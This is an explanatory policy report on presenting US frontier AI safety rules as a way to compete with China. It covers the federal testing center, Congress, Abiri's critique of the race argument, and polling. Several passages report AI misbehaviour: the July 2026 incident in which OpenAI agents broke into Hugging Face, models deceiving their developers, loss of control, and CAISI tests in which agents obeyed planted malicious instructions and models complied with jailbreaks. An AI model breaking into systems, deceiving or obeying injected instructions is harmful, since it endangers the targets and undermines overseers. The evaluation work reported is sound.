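# Presenting frontier AI safety rules as a way to compete with China

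## What the strategy is and how its results can be judged

Opponents of US safety rules for the most capable AI models often make the China race argument, which is that binding rules would slow American developers and let Chinese ones take the lead. Since 2024, many supporters have replied that some rules would help the United States win, by protecting American models from foreign spies or by giving the government early warning of what a new model could do in the wrong hands. Security framing means justifying a safety measure as protection against foreign adversaries or as help in competing with China.

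Both positions appear in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the Trump administration issued on July 23, 2025. In the copy held by AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration insists that the private sector be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" so that the country can keep its lead. It also recommends that a Commerce Department center test frontier models for national-security risks. And it wants the government to require every institution with federal research money to use DNA suppliers that check orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The administration was removing AI rules but still asked for a few on security grounds, and the strategy tries to use that opening.

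### Frontier models, weights and testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind behind the leading chatbots and coding assistants. In American law, each statute or order sets its own definition. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that excelled at biology but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

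Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. Some developers publish their weights, and the public can then download and modify these open-weight models. Others keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access. Theft is the main security worry for closed models, since a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. The administration's Action Plan, though, encourages open release, partly for its "geostrategic value". Competition with China can therefore be an argument for publishing weights as well as for guarding them.

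Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. Testers get early access and set the model tasks such as breaking into a practice network, then see how far it gets. The Action Plan lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among the risks to test for. It also gives a competitive reason for testing, which is that American models lead, so their dangers are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. A test cannot stop a release by itself. Someone needs the legal power to delay or forbid the release after a bad result, and whether anyone has that power depends on the instrument the government has used.

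### Who is bound, and what happens on refusal

A statute passed by Congress can bind any company or person it covers and punish violations with fines, prison or a ban on sale. It lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. But the duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 fall on federal agencies. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Congress used the act to direct research funding and to have NIST, the federal standards institute, write a voluntary risk management framework for companies.

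An agency can write regulations when a statute authorizes it to. Regulations bind private parties much as statutes do, with the penalties that the underlying statute allows. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. Congress did not have to vote on the rule because the department already had authority over exports. An agency can also withdraw a rule without a vote in Congress.

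An executive order is an instruction from the president that officials in the executive branch must follow. It generally doesn't bind companies unless it draws on a statute that gives the president power over private conduct. Under Executive Order 14409, officials "shall" design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. A president can also easily rescind an earlier order, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110.

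The government can attach conditions to grants and contracts. These bind only those who accept the money, and those who refuse usually lose nothing else, so a laboratory that relies on private funds can avoid them. The DNA recommendation in the Action Plan works this way, as does a recommendation that agencies contract only with language-model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The administration also wants agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules may make that funding less effective, which would use federal money to discourage regulation.

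Last, the government can ask companies to sign voluntary agreements, but these cover only the companies that sign, and a signatory can often withdraw. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is responsible for making such agreements with AI companies. A company that refuses faces no legal penalty, though it may well consider the risk to its federal contracts before deciding.

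For the purpose of judging the strategy, a binding rule is a duty that a named party must meet and that an agency or court can enforce with a penalty or prohibition. Statutes and regulations can create such a duty for a whole industry, and funding conditions can create one for recipients. An executive order like the one from June 2026 binds officials but does not bind developers.

### Two routes through Congress

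A federal statute is the most durable of these instruments and the hardest to get. The cases turn on two ways of getting one.

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to pass the bill at once, and if nobody objects, it passes with little or no debate and probably no recorded vote. *Bypassing Senate Committees*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes this as regular practice for noncontroversial bills. Party leaders check with their members beforehand, a process known as hotlining. One objection defeats the request, and a senator may object for any reason, according to CRS's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017).

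Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent in September 2026. By then, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut", which left few options besides this shortcut. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for consent to a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in advanced models, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Anews' headline on Kennedy's attempt, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), is accurate about the procedure but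 misleading about senators' opinions, because a single senator stopped each bill and the others never voted.

If a senator objects, the majority leader can still move to take up the bill. That motion needs only a simple majority, but senators can usually filibuster it by debating it without limit. Ending debate requires a cloture vote, usually by three-fifths of all senators, or 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can typically follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). Opponents can then filibuster the bill itself. Few sponsors of an AI bill can expect the leader to spend that much floor time on it.

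The other route is to put a measure inside a bill that Congress expects to pass anyway. The National Defense Authorization Act sets Defense Department policy and authorizes the department's spending each year. Congress had enacted one for 64 years in a row as of fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Partly because of that record, members often use it to carry bills that belong to other committees. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021.

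Party leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees can still keep a measure out of the defense act, and the White House typically lobbies for changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led a lobbying campaign with White House backing that got a chip-sales measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed. On December 3, 2026, three other chip bills won the last approval they needed for inclusion, from the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to people who spoke to Eastland anonymously, but the bills were not yet law. The defense act itself can also stall. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, a vote on July 14, 2026 to end debate on taking up the fiscal 2027 version failed even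 though it went 50 to 46 in favor.

A defense bill also seems to suit some AI measures better than others. The three chip bills target China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The House version of the fiscal 2027 act would create a program for reporting AI incidents, but only for Defense Department systems. None of these provisions sets requirements that an AI developer must meet before releasing a model to the public.

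### What to ask of each measure

Eight cases test the strategy:

- the federal testing center
- the protection of model weights
- DNA synthesis screening
- the voluntary review and White House accord of 2026
- the export controls on two models of the AI company Anthropic
- bills for mandatory testing
- two broader federal bills, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act
- state safety laws, and the federal effort to override them

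The same questions apply to each measure. What does it require, and of whom? Who enforces it, and with what penalty? Which risks does it cover? What changed when its supporters, or the officials in charge of it, justified it differently?

A measure may gain votes as a security measure but lose its penalty, or keep the penalty but cover only cyberattacks. Dilution is the loss of covered risks, duties or enforcement when a measure gets a new justification. Suppose a Model Testing Act requires developers to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons, and fines them $1 million for each day they sell an untested one. Its sponsor then reintroduces it as a bill to beat China. The new version keeps the title and the provision that developers "shall" test, but it drops the fine and allows the Commerce Department only to request the results. The duty to test is still in the text, but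 a developer that skips the test faces no penalty.

The effect of a new justification is harder to establish than the text of a rule. CAISI got its present tasks after a change of president, so if a task disappeared, Trump's officials might have dropped it whatever argument its supporters made. A measure that was about security from the start has no earlier version to compare it with. State safety laws give a partial check, since they put duties on some of the same companies without going through Congress. A measure's progress also matters, because a bill that one senator has introduced and another has blocked shows what support the argument can attract but doesn't bind anyone yet.

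### From the AI Safety Institute to the 2026 midterms

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in 2023. In June 2025, under Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI. The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, and Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. By October 2026 the testing body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the executive branch was using "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI in general. On November 3 voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues' December 1 count put these at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice, and later in November House members of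 both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write AI bills. When the new majorities take over in January 2027, Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed for cloture, and Trump will still be able to veto bills.

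## Arguments for and against the security framing

The case for the security framing starts with the fact that supporters of AI rules have needed Republican votes since 2024 and still need them after the midterms. It also includes claims about the law and the technology, whose truth doesn't depend on how anyone votes.

### The supporters' case

Many legislators who distrust regulation worry about China, so supporters present safety rules to them as a defense measure. Republican voters seem to share the concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans think it important for the United States to be the AI leader, compared with 34% of Democrats.

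Advocates took this approach in early 2025, when the administration sought public comment on its coming AI Action Plan. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, sorted its requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. Under deterrence, it asked for more intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. The reporting requirements would fall on American companies, although anyone who read only the heading would take them for a measure against foreign rivals.

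The best evidence that talk of China moves legislators comes from opponents of AI regulation. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favor AI regulation until he mentions China, and who then want American companies to win. The argument therefore has force in Washington, but it is unclear whether it can win support for a new duty on developers as effectively as it wins support for opposing one.

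Supporters also point to legal powers that already exist. The export authority behind the November 2026 rule on chip rental also let the government put export controls on two Anthropic models that June. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted to build on this authority by adding a licensing and notification regime for controlled chips, along with technology to verify where the chips are. It also suggested turning the AI Safety Institute toward export-control enforcement, which would have given the institute enforcement work but probably taken it away from testing models. Export law governs what foreigners can get, so it is poorly suited to making a model safer for Americans.

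The claim that safety and security partly overlap seems the hardest to dispute. When model weights are stolen, the developer loses control over misuse and the United States loses some of its lead. Unreliable models raise a similar problem. In *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and calls this opacity "a serious national security risk" when AI guides defense systems or intelligence work. A general who can't predict what a system will do has a problem whether or not China is ahead. But the overlap is limited, since a developer could guard a reliable model perfectly and still sell it to an employer who uses it to discriminate.

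Finally, supporters want to answer the China race argument by denying that rules would make the United States lose its lead. *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026) compares AI with cars, for which the federal government requires testing, seatbelts and airbags before a sale instead of leaving everything to lawsuits after a crash. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so his employer has a stake in which rules Congress chooses. His comparison shows that national standards and a strong industry can coexist, but not that the standards helped the industry compete. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, makes the fullest argument that standards help an industry compete.

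### Abiri's test of the race argument

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. On this view a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that the view needs three premises, and that all of them must hold:

- **Durable lead.** A burst of deregulated speed produces a long-lasting gap that rivals can't quickly close.
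- **Low drag.** Safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them brings a real gain in speed.
- **Net security benefit.** Arriving first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a durable American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and on the mathematics test MATH from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to AI know-how spreading through published models, researchers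 who change jobs, security breaches and falling costs.

The figures end in February 2025, so they don't show how large the gap was in late 2026. They may also understate the gap. Scores on an old test bunch together as every leading model approaches the maximum, and two chatbots that users like equally well may differ in their ability to break into networks.

Abiri's evidence against the low-drag premise comes mostly from other industries. Firms in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial program, got authorization 40% faster than under the standard process. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. Abiri admits that badly designed rules do slow firms down, citing the Dodd-Frank financial reform, which cost banks over $50 billion a year.

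These cases show that a well-funded regulator can become faster, but not that review has no downside for AI developers. A ten-month review would be quick for a drug, but it could last longer than the entire American lead as Abiri measures it. He reports that most leading Chinese language models cleared the state's filing process within weeks, but that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. As early evidence from AI regulation, he cites a finding that 57% of institutional investors see regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but that finding concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

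To assess the net-benefit premise, Abiri asks how deregulation would affect specific dangers over time. He expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks within about a year, and argues that the main remedies (labels showing where a video came from, disclosure duties, liability for platforms) all need regulation. Over one to three years, he worries about biological weapons. The proposed defenses against them include screening DNA orders and evaluating models before release. Beyond that, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at strategically important thinking.

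Abiri takes up the best arguments for racing to build AGI. One is that democracies must get there first to build in good values. Abiri answers that being first gives no lasting control, because others can copy and modify whatever the winner builds. The principle is sound, but one of his examples is faulty. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but his footnote cites a March 2023 story about an earlier Llama model. Another argument is that safety researchers need the newest systems to learn how they fail, so rules that delay those systems also delay the research. He replies that developers already have full access to their models and still struggle to correct deception, and that required testing and staged release would give researchers more structured chances to study it.

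Abiri's arguments mostly support security-based rules. He accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation defeats it, so a supporter of model testing or DNA screening can use much of his third argument unchanged.

Abiri's argument against a durable lead is more of a problem for supporters. If rivals can catch up within months by legitimate means, guarding model weights and restricting chip exports preserve the lead only for months. Abiri makes this point about chip controls, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a competitive model on export-restricted chips. The argument weakens the nonproliferation part of the Action Fund's program insofar as its purpose is to stay ahead. It is less damaging to the case for nonproliferation as a way to prevent harm. A criminal group that steals the weights of a model useful for bioweapons might never have been able to train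 one itself, so keeping the model from that group is valuable even if China has an equivalent within months.

A defender of racing can also argue that if the United States is only a few months ahead, a review that lasts a few months could erase its lead. Abiri replies that so brief an advantage isn't worth permanent risks. The disagreement then depends on what a country could do with a short lead. If a few months of superiority were enough to disable a rival's defenses or secure one's own, speed could be very valuable, and measurements of how fast rivals catch up can't rule that out.

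### Objections and replies

Critics of the framing worry first that it leaves out some of the gravest AI risks, because legislators who think about security look for an enemy and these risks don't have one. Loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't correct it, could begin in an American company with no foreign involvement. Discrimination and job loss don't depend on a foreign adversary either. The focus has already narrowed somewhat in Executive Order 14409, which defines a covered model solely in cyber terms.

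Supporters can reply that officials are free to define security broadly. ARI notes that the Action Plan calls for research on controlling AI systems and for evaluations of how models might "behave unpredictably". Abiri goes further and treats disinformation, platform liability and loss of control as security matters. Lehane proposes that the federal government handle the most powerful systems and states handle consumer protection, civil rights and AI in schools. These replies help, but a broad definition loses some of the political advantage, because a senator who votes for a bill out of concern about Chinese spies hasn't agreed to make social media companies liable for fake videos.

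Another objection is that using the race to argue for safety rules endorses the race, which is one reason developers hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some Biden officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first, and tried to do so by restricting its access to chips. Abiri adds the idea of a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe. The offensive cyber capabilities that the Action Fund recommends could easily have that effect.

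The Action Fund would presumably answer that deterrence is meant to slow the race, since its stated aim is to discourage rivals from "destabilizing AI projects". If a rival holds back, American developers face less pressure. But this works only if Chinese leaders read the threat as intended, and they might speed up instead. A more modest reply seems better. American officials already believed they were in a race, and a requirement to lock up model weights gives developers no new reason to rush. The objection applies more to arguments that make the lead itself the goal than to arguments for testing or for rules against theft.

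The most awkward objection for supporters is that their premise is also used to argue for deregulation. In 2025, Senator Cruz announced a hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. Meta put over $85 million into an influence campaign that ran ads calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft. The developers' submissions on the Action Plan, as Abiri quotes them, combine the security and deregulation arguments. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system rapidly, but also to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership on national security while warning that state rules could undermine it. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, also citing security.

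Supporters fairly answer that their opponents were already using the China argument and would go on using it unopposed. Abiri's article also shows that a person can accept the security goal and reject deregulation. But once both sides share the security premise, they could strike a dangerous bargain. In his 2026 article, Lehane praises federal testing and asks for one national standard for the most powerful systems, but the Commerce Department's testing center works through voluntary agreements. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models without giving the center power to require tests, promises that nobody can enforce would replace developers' duties under state law.

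### Securitization and official discretion

Critics also fear that security measures leave decisions to officials who work in secret. When the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the rules cover, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how issues come to be treated as security matters, a process they called securitization. According to Guo and Zhang's summary in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the theory's main claim is that security is a status people construct, and that an issue acquires this status when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival that demands extraordinary measures.

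If a president declares that a technology threatens the nation's existence, and Congress and the public believe it, they may tolerate steps they would reject in ordinary politics, such as an order without a vote or a finding without published evidence. The technology is the same, but the president has more room to act because Congress and the public accepted the description. Under the theory, the threat may be real, but even a real danger becomes a security issue only when an audience accepts it as one.

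In American AI policy, both opponents and supporters of safety rules have cited the threat from China to justify extraordinary measures. Abiri objects that talk of a race turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival", and in his account it is used to justify removing safeguards. Supporters of security-based rules describe the same threat but ask for controls. Either way, officials gain discretion that the next administration can use for purposes the original supporters dislike. ARI raises a similar concern that officials could use the Action Plan's vague demand for "objective" models in federal contracts to exclude developers whose ethical safeguards they dislike.

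The best reply is that some secrecy is unavoidable. Lehane argues that preventing the most serious risks takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. Publishing a test of how well a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. That risk justifies keeping the test's contents secret, but the government could still publish its criteria, the number of models it tested and what it did about the results.

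Guo and Zhang think that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but says little about what governments do next. They compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025 and built a network of terms for each. Their program moved a window of 15 words through the text and linked terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict. The measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

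NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) the share that contain both terms. A value of 0 means that the two terms meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang discarded negative links, though they kept some links for central words such as "AI" and "safety" on the basis of raw counts. They also calculated each term's degree centrality, the share of other terms to which it has a link.

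| Texts | Term with the highest degree centrality | Terms closest to "safety", with NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk (0.367) | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by the same words. The EU certifies AI as a product that might harm health or rights, the United States manages it as an engineering system that should perform reliably, and China treats it as infrastructure on which social order depends. If they are right, calling AI a threat in Washington would tend to produce risk assessment and industry self-regulation, because American institutions handle most risks that way. The voluntary framework in Executive Order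 14409 fits that prediction.

The American result is fragile, however. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts, compared with 154 in the European ones. Since the window is 15 words long, a single use of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15, which implies that each word occurs only once in the US texts. The finding that American officials understand safety as robustness therefore depends on a sentence or two. The only US document that Guo and Zhang name is Biden's since-rescinded Executive Order 14110. They also compare countries rather than comparing security-based rules with other rules, so their method can't show what the security framing adds.

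### Survey evidence

Researchers could test the supporters' political claim fairly directly by describing the same AI rule to randomly assigned groups, giving each group a different reason for it (competition with China, national security or public safety), and comparing support. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published, so the size of the security framing's effect on support is unknown.

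The closest test of the security framing is a 2018 experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, ran it as part of a survey of 2,000 people, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. All participants read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles: a call to invest heavily and stay ahead, a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to catastrophic war, or an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for all humanity. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead made little difference, perhaps because the introduction had already told everyone about the race. The questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, but not rules for AI developers.

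Another experiment did measure support for regulation, but it presented AI as a threat to jobs. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that this raised support among people with more knowledge of technology. So a domestic harm can persuade at least some people without any mention of a foreign enemy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people in seven countries to choose between policies with varying features. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. These results don't show which reasons would persuade people to support regulation.

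Polls suggest that most Americans value US leadership in AI but prefer stricter rules when they have to choose. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which asked about leadership alone, 72% of 2,000 Americans rated it at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll that made voters choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Semafor reported that guardrails were also more popular than leading China in technology in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers with an interest in AI rules. If these polls are right, most voters don't need the China argument to support AI rules. Republican legislators might, but polls of the public can't establish that.

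Campaigners have also tried arguments that don't depend on China. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which researchers first used a script that mentioned Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. They then replaced those references with an account of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says that many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, were horrified. Focus groups can't measure how large the effect would be among voters. The new script also dropped three famous names when it added the incident, so either change could have made it more persuasive.

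## The federal testing center and its three names

The Commerce Department's testing center did similar work before and after the Trump administration gave it a new justification, which allows an unusually direct, task-by-task comparison of its old and new missions.

The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no general power to make companies follow its standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the office's job as defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. Its officials defined those risks broadly to include risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

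None of this put a duty on developers. Biden separately directed the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, ending the main federal duty on frontier developers months before Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned his attention to the institute.

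### What Lutnick kept, added and dropped

Lutnick announced the change on June 3, 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never issued a standard that companies had to follow. He gave its successor, CAISI, six tasks, most of them about national security.

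| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Guidance for industry | Safety, including ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Security of AI systems, and help with voluntary standards |
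| Foreign models | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and covert influence |
| Work abroad | Building a network of national safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards |
| Individual rights | Part of the mission | Not mentioned |

The tests for weapons-related risks predated CAISI. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute brought defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence officials into a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI kept. Lutnick preserved the security work that Biden's officials had started but removed much of the other work they had given the center. By the definition of dilution used here, the center lost covered risks but no enforcement power, since it had never had any.

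The word "demonstrable" may have narrowed the mission further. It fits harms that a tester can measure in a model today better than harms that researchers expect from later models. In June 2025 most of the evidence about loss of control came from laboratory experiments and forecasts, so an official could have cited Lutnick's wording to exclude that risk. The wording still left room to study it, because the three risks Lutnick named were only examples.

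Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view on testing and Carvao's on nearly everything else. The sharpest reversal was in the work abroad, where officials had been helping other governments build safety institutes and were now told to argue against those governments' rules.

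### What a testing agreement allows

The institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026.

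According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its public release and do other research with the developer. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce, and testing can happen in classified settings. Classified settings matter for weapons questions because an evaluator who can't use classified knowledge may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right.

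Developers also "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial chatbot normally refuses to help with an attack, and an evaluator who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. Testing the unguarded version shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards, or who found a reliable way around them.

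The agreements let the developer decide whether to submit a model for testing and whether to release it. Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks, and CAISI finds that the model can break into a water utility's control system without help. Officials can tell the company, warn other agencies and propose a fix, but they can't order a delay. NIST refers only to "driving voluntary product improvements", and a company that dislikes the findings can release the model anyway or decline to submit the next one.

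Meta, which also develops frontier models, appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement. Even an agreement with CAISI doesn't guarantee that the agencies that most urgently need access to a model will get it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model capable of large-scale autonomous cyberattacks, in spring 2026. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it. That account comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants Congress to give the center more money.

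### Public reports on Chinese models, private ones on American models

The new task of evaluating adversary models produced CAISI's best-known work. On September 30, 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The evaluators used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. They measured ability, cost, resistance to attack and political bias:

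- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were processing, to see whether the agents would abandon the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed the planted instructions 12 times as often as those built on American frontier models.
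- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, that same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

The results on hijacking and jailbreaks are safety findings. By presenting them as part of a contest between countries, CAISI made resistance to misuse something American companies could be seen to lead in, and a supporter of the security framing can fairly count that as a gain. The ability results are also relevant to the argument about a race with China, though less clearly. They offer some reassurance by showing that DeepSeek was behind in autumn 2025, but they don't show whether the gap was a few months or years, so they don't answer Abiri's objection that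 a lead of months isn't worth much.

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese company when it was released, but still behind the leading American models.

These reports mark a shift in what the center tells the public. In late 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two prominent evaluations that followed the renaming, of DeepSeek and Kimi, measured Chinese models against American ones.

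However, CAISI has probably spent far more of its testing time on American models than its published reports suggest, and kept most of the results private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with American developers, according to NIST, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the imbalance has an innocent explanation or results from CAISI's June 2025 mission. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so CAISI can test their models without permission and owes the companies no confidentiality. A report on an unreleased American model could expose trade secrets or show attackers where to look. The mission, however, gives officials a reason to publicize weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones.

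By August 2026 even this partial openness had ended, and members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. This comes from an Associated Press story of November 8, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The story also states that the center has stopped publishing its research, which seems too broad, because it still issues methods and guidance. On November 24, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), officials asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI.)

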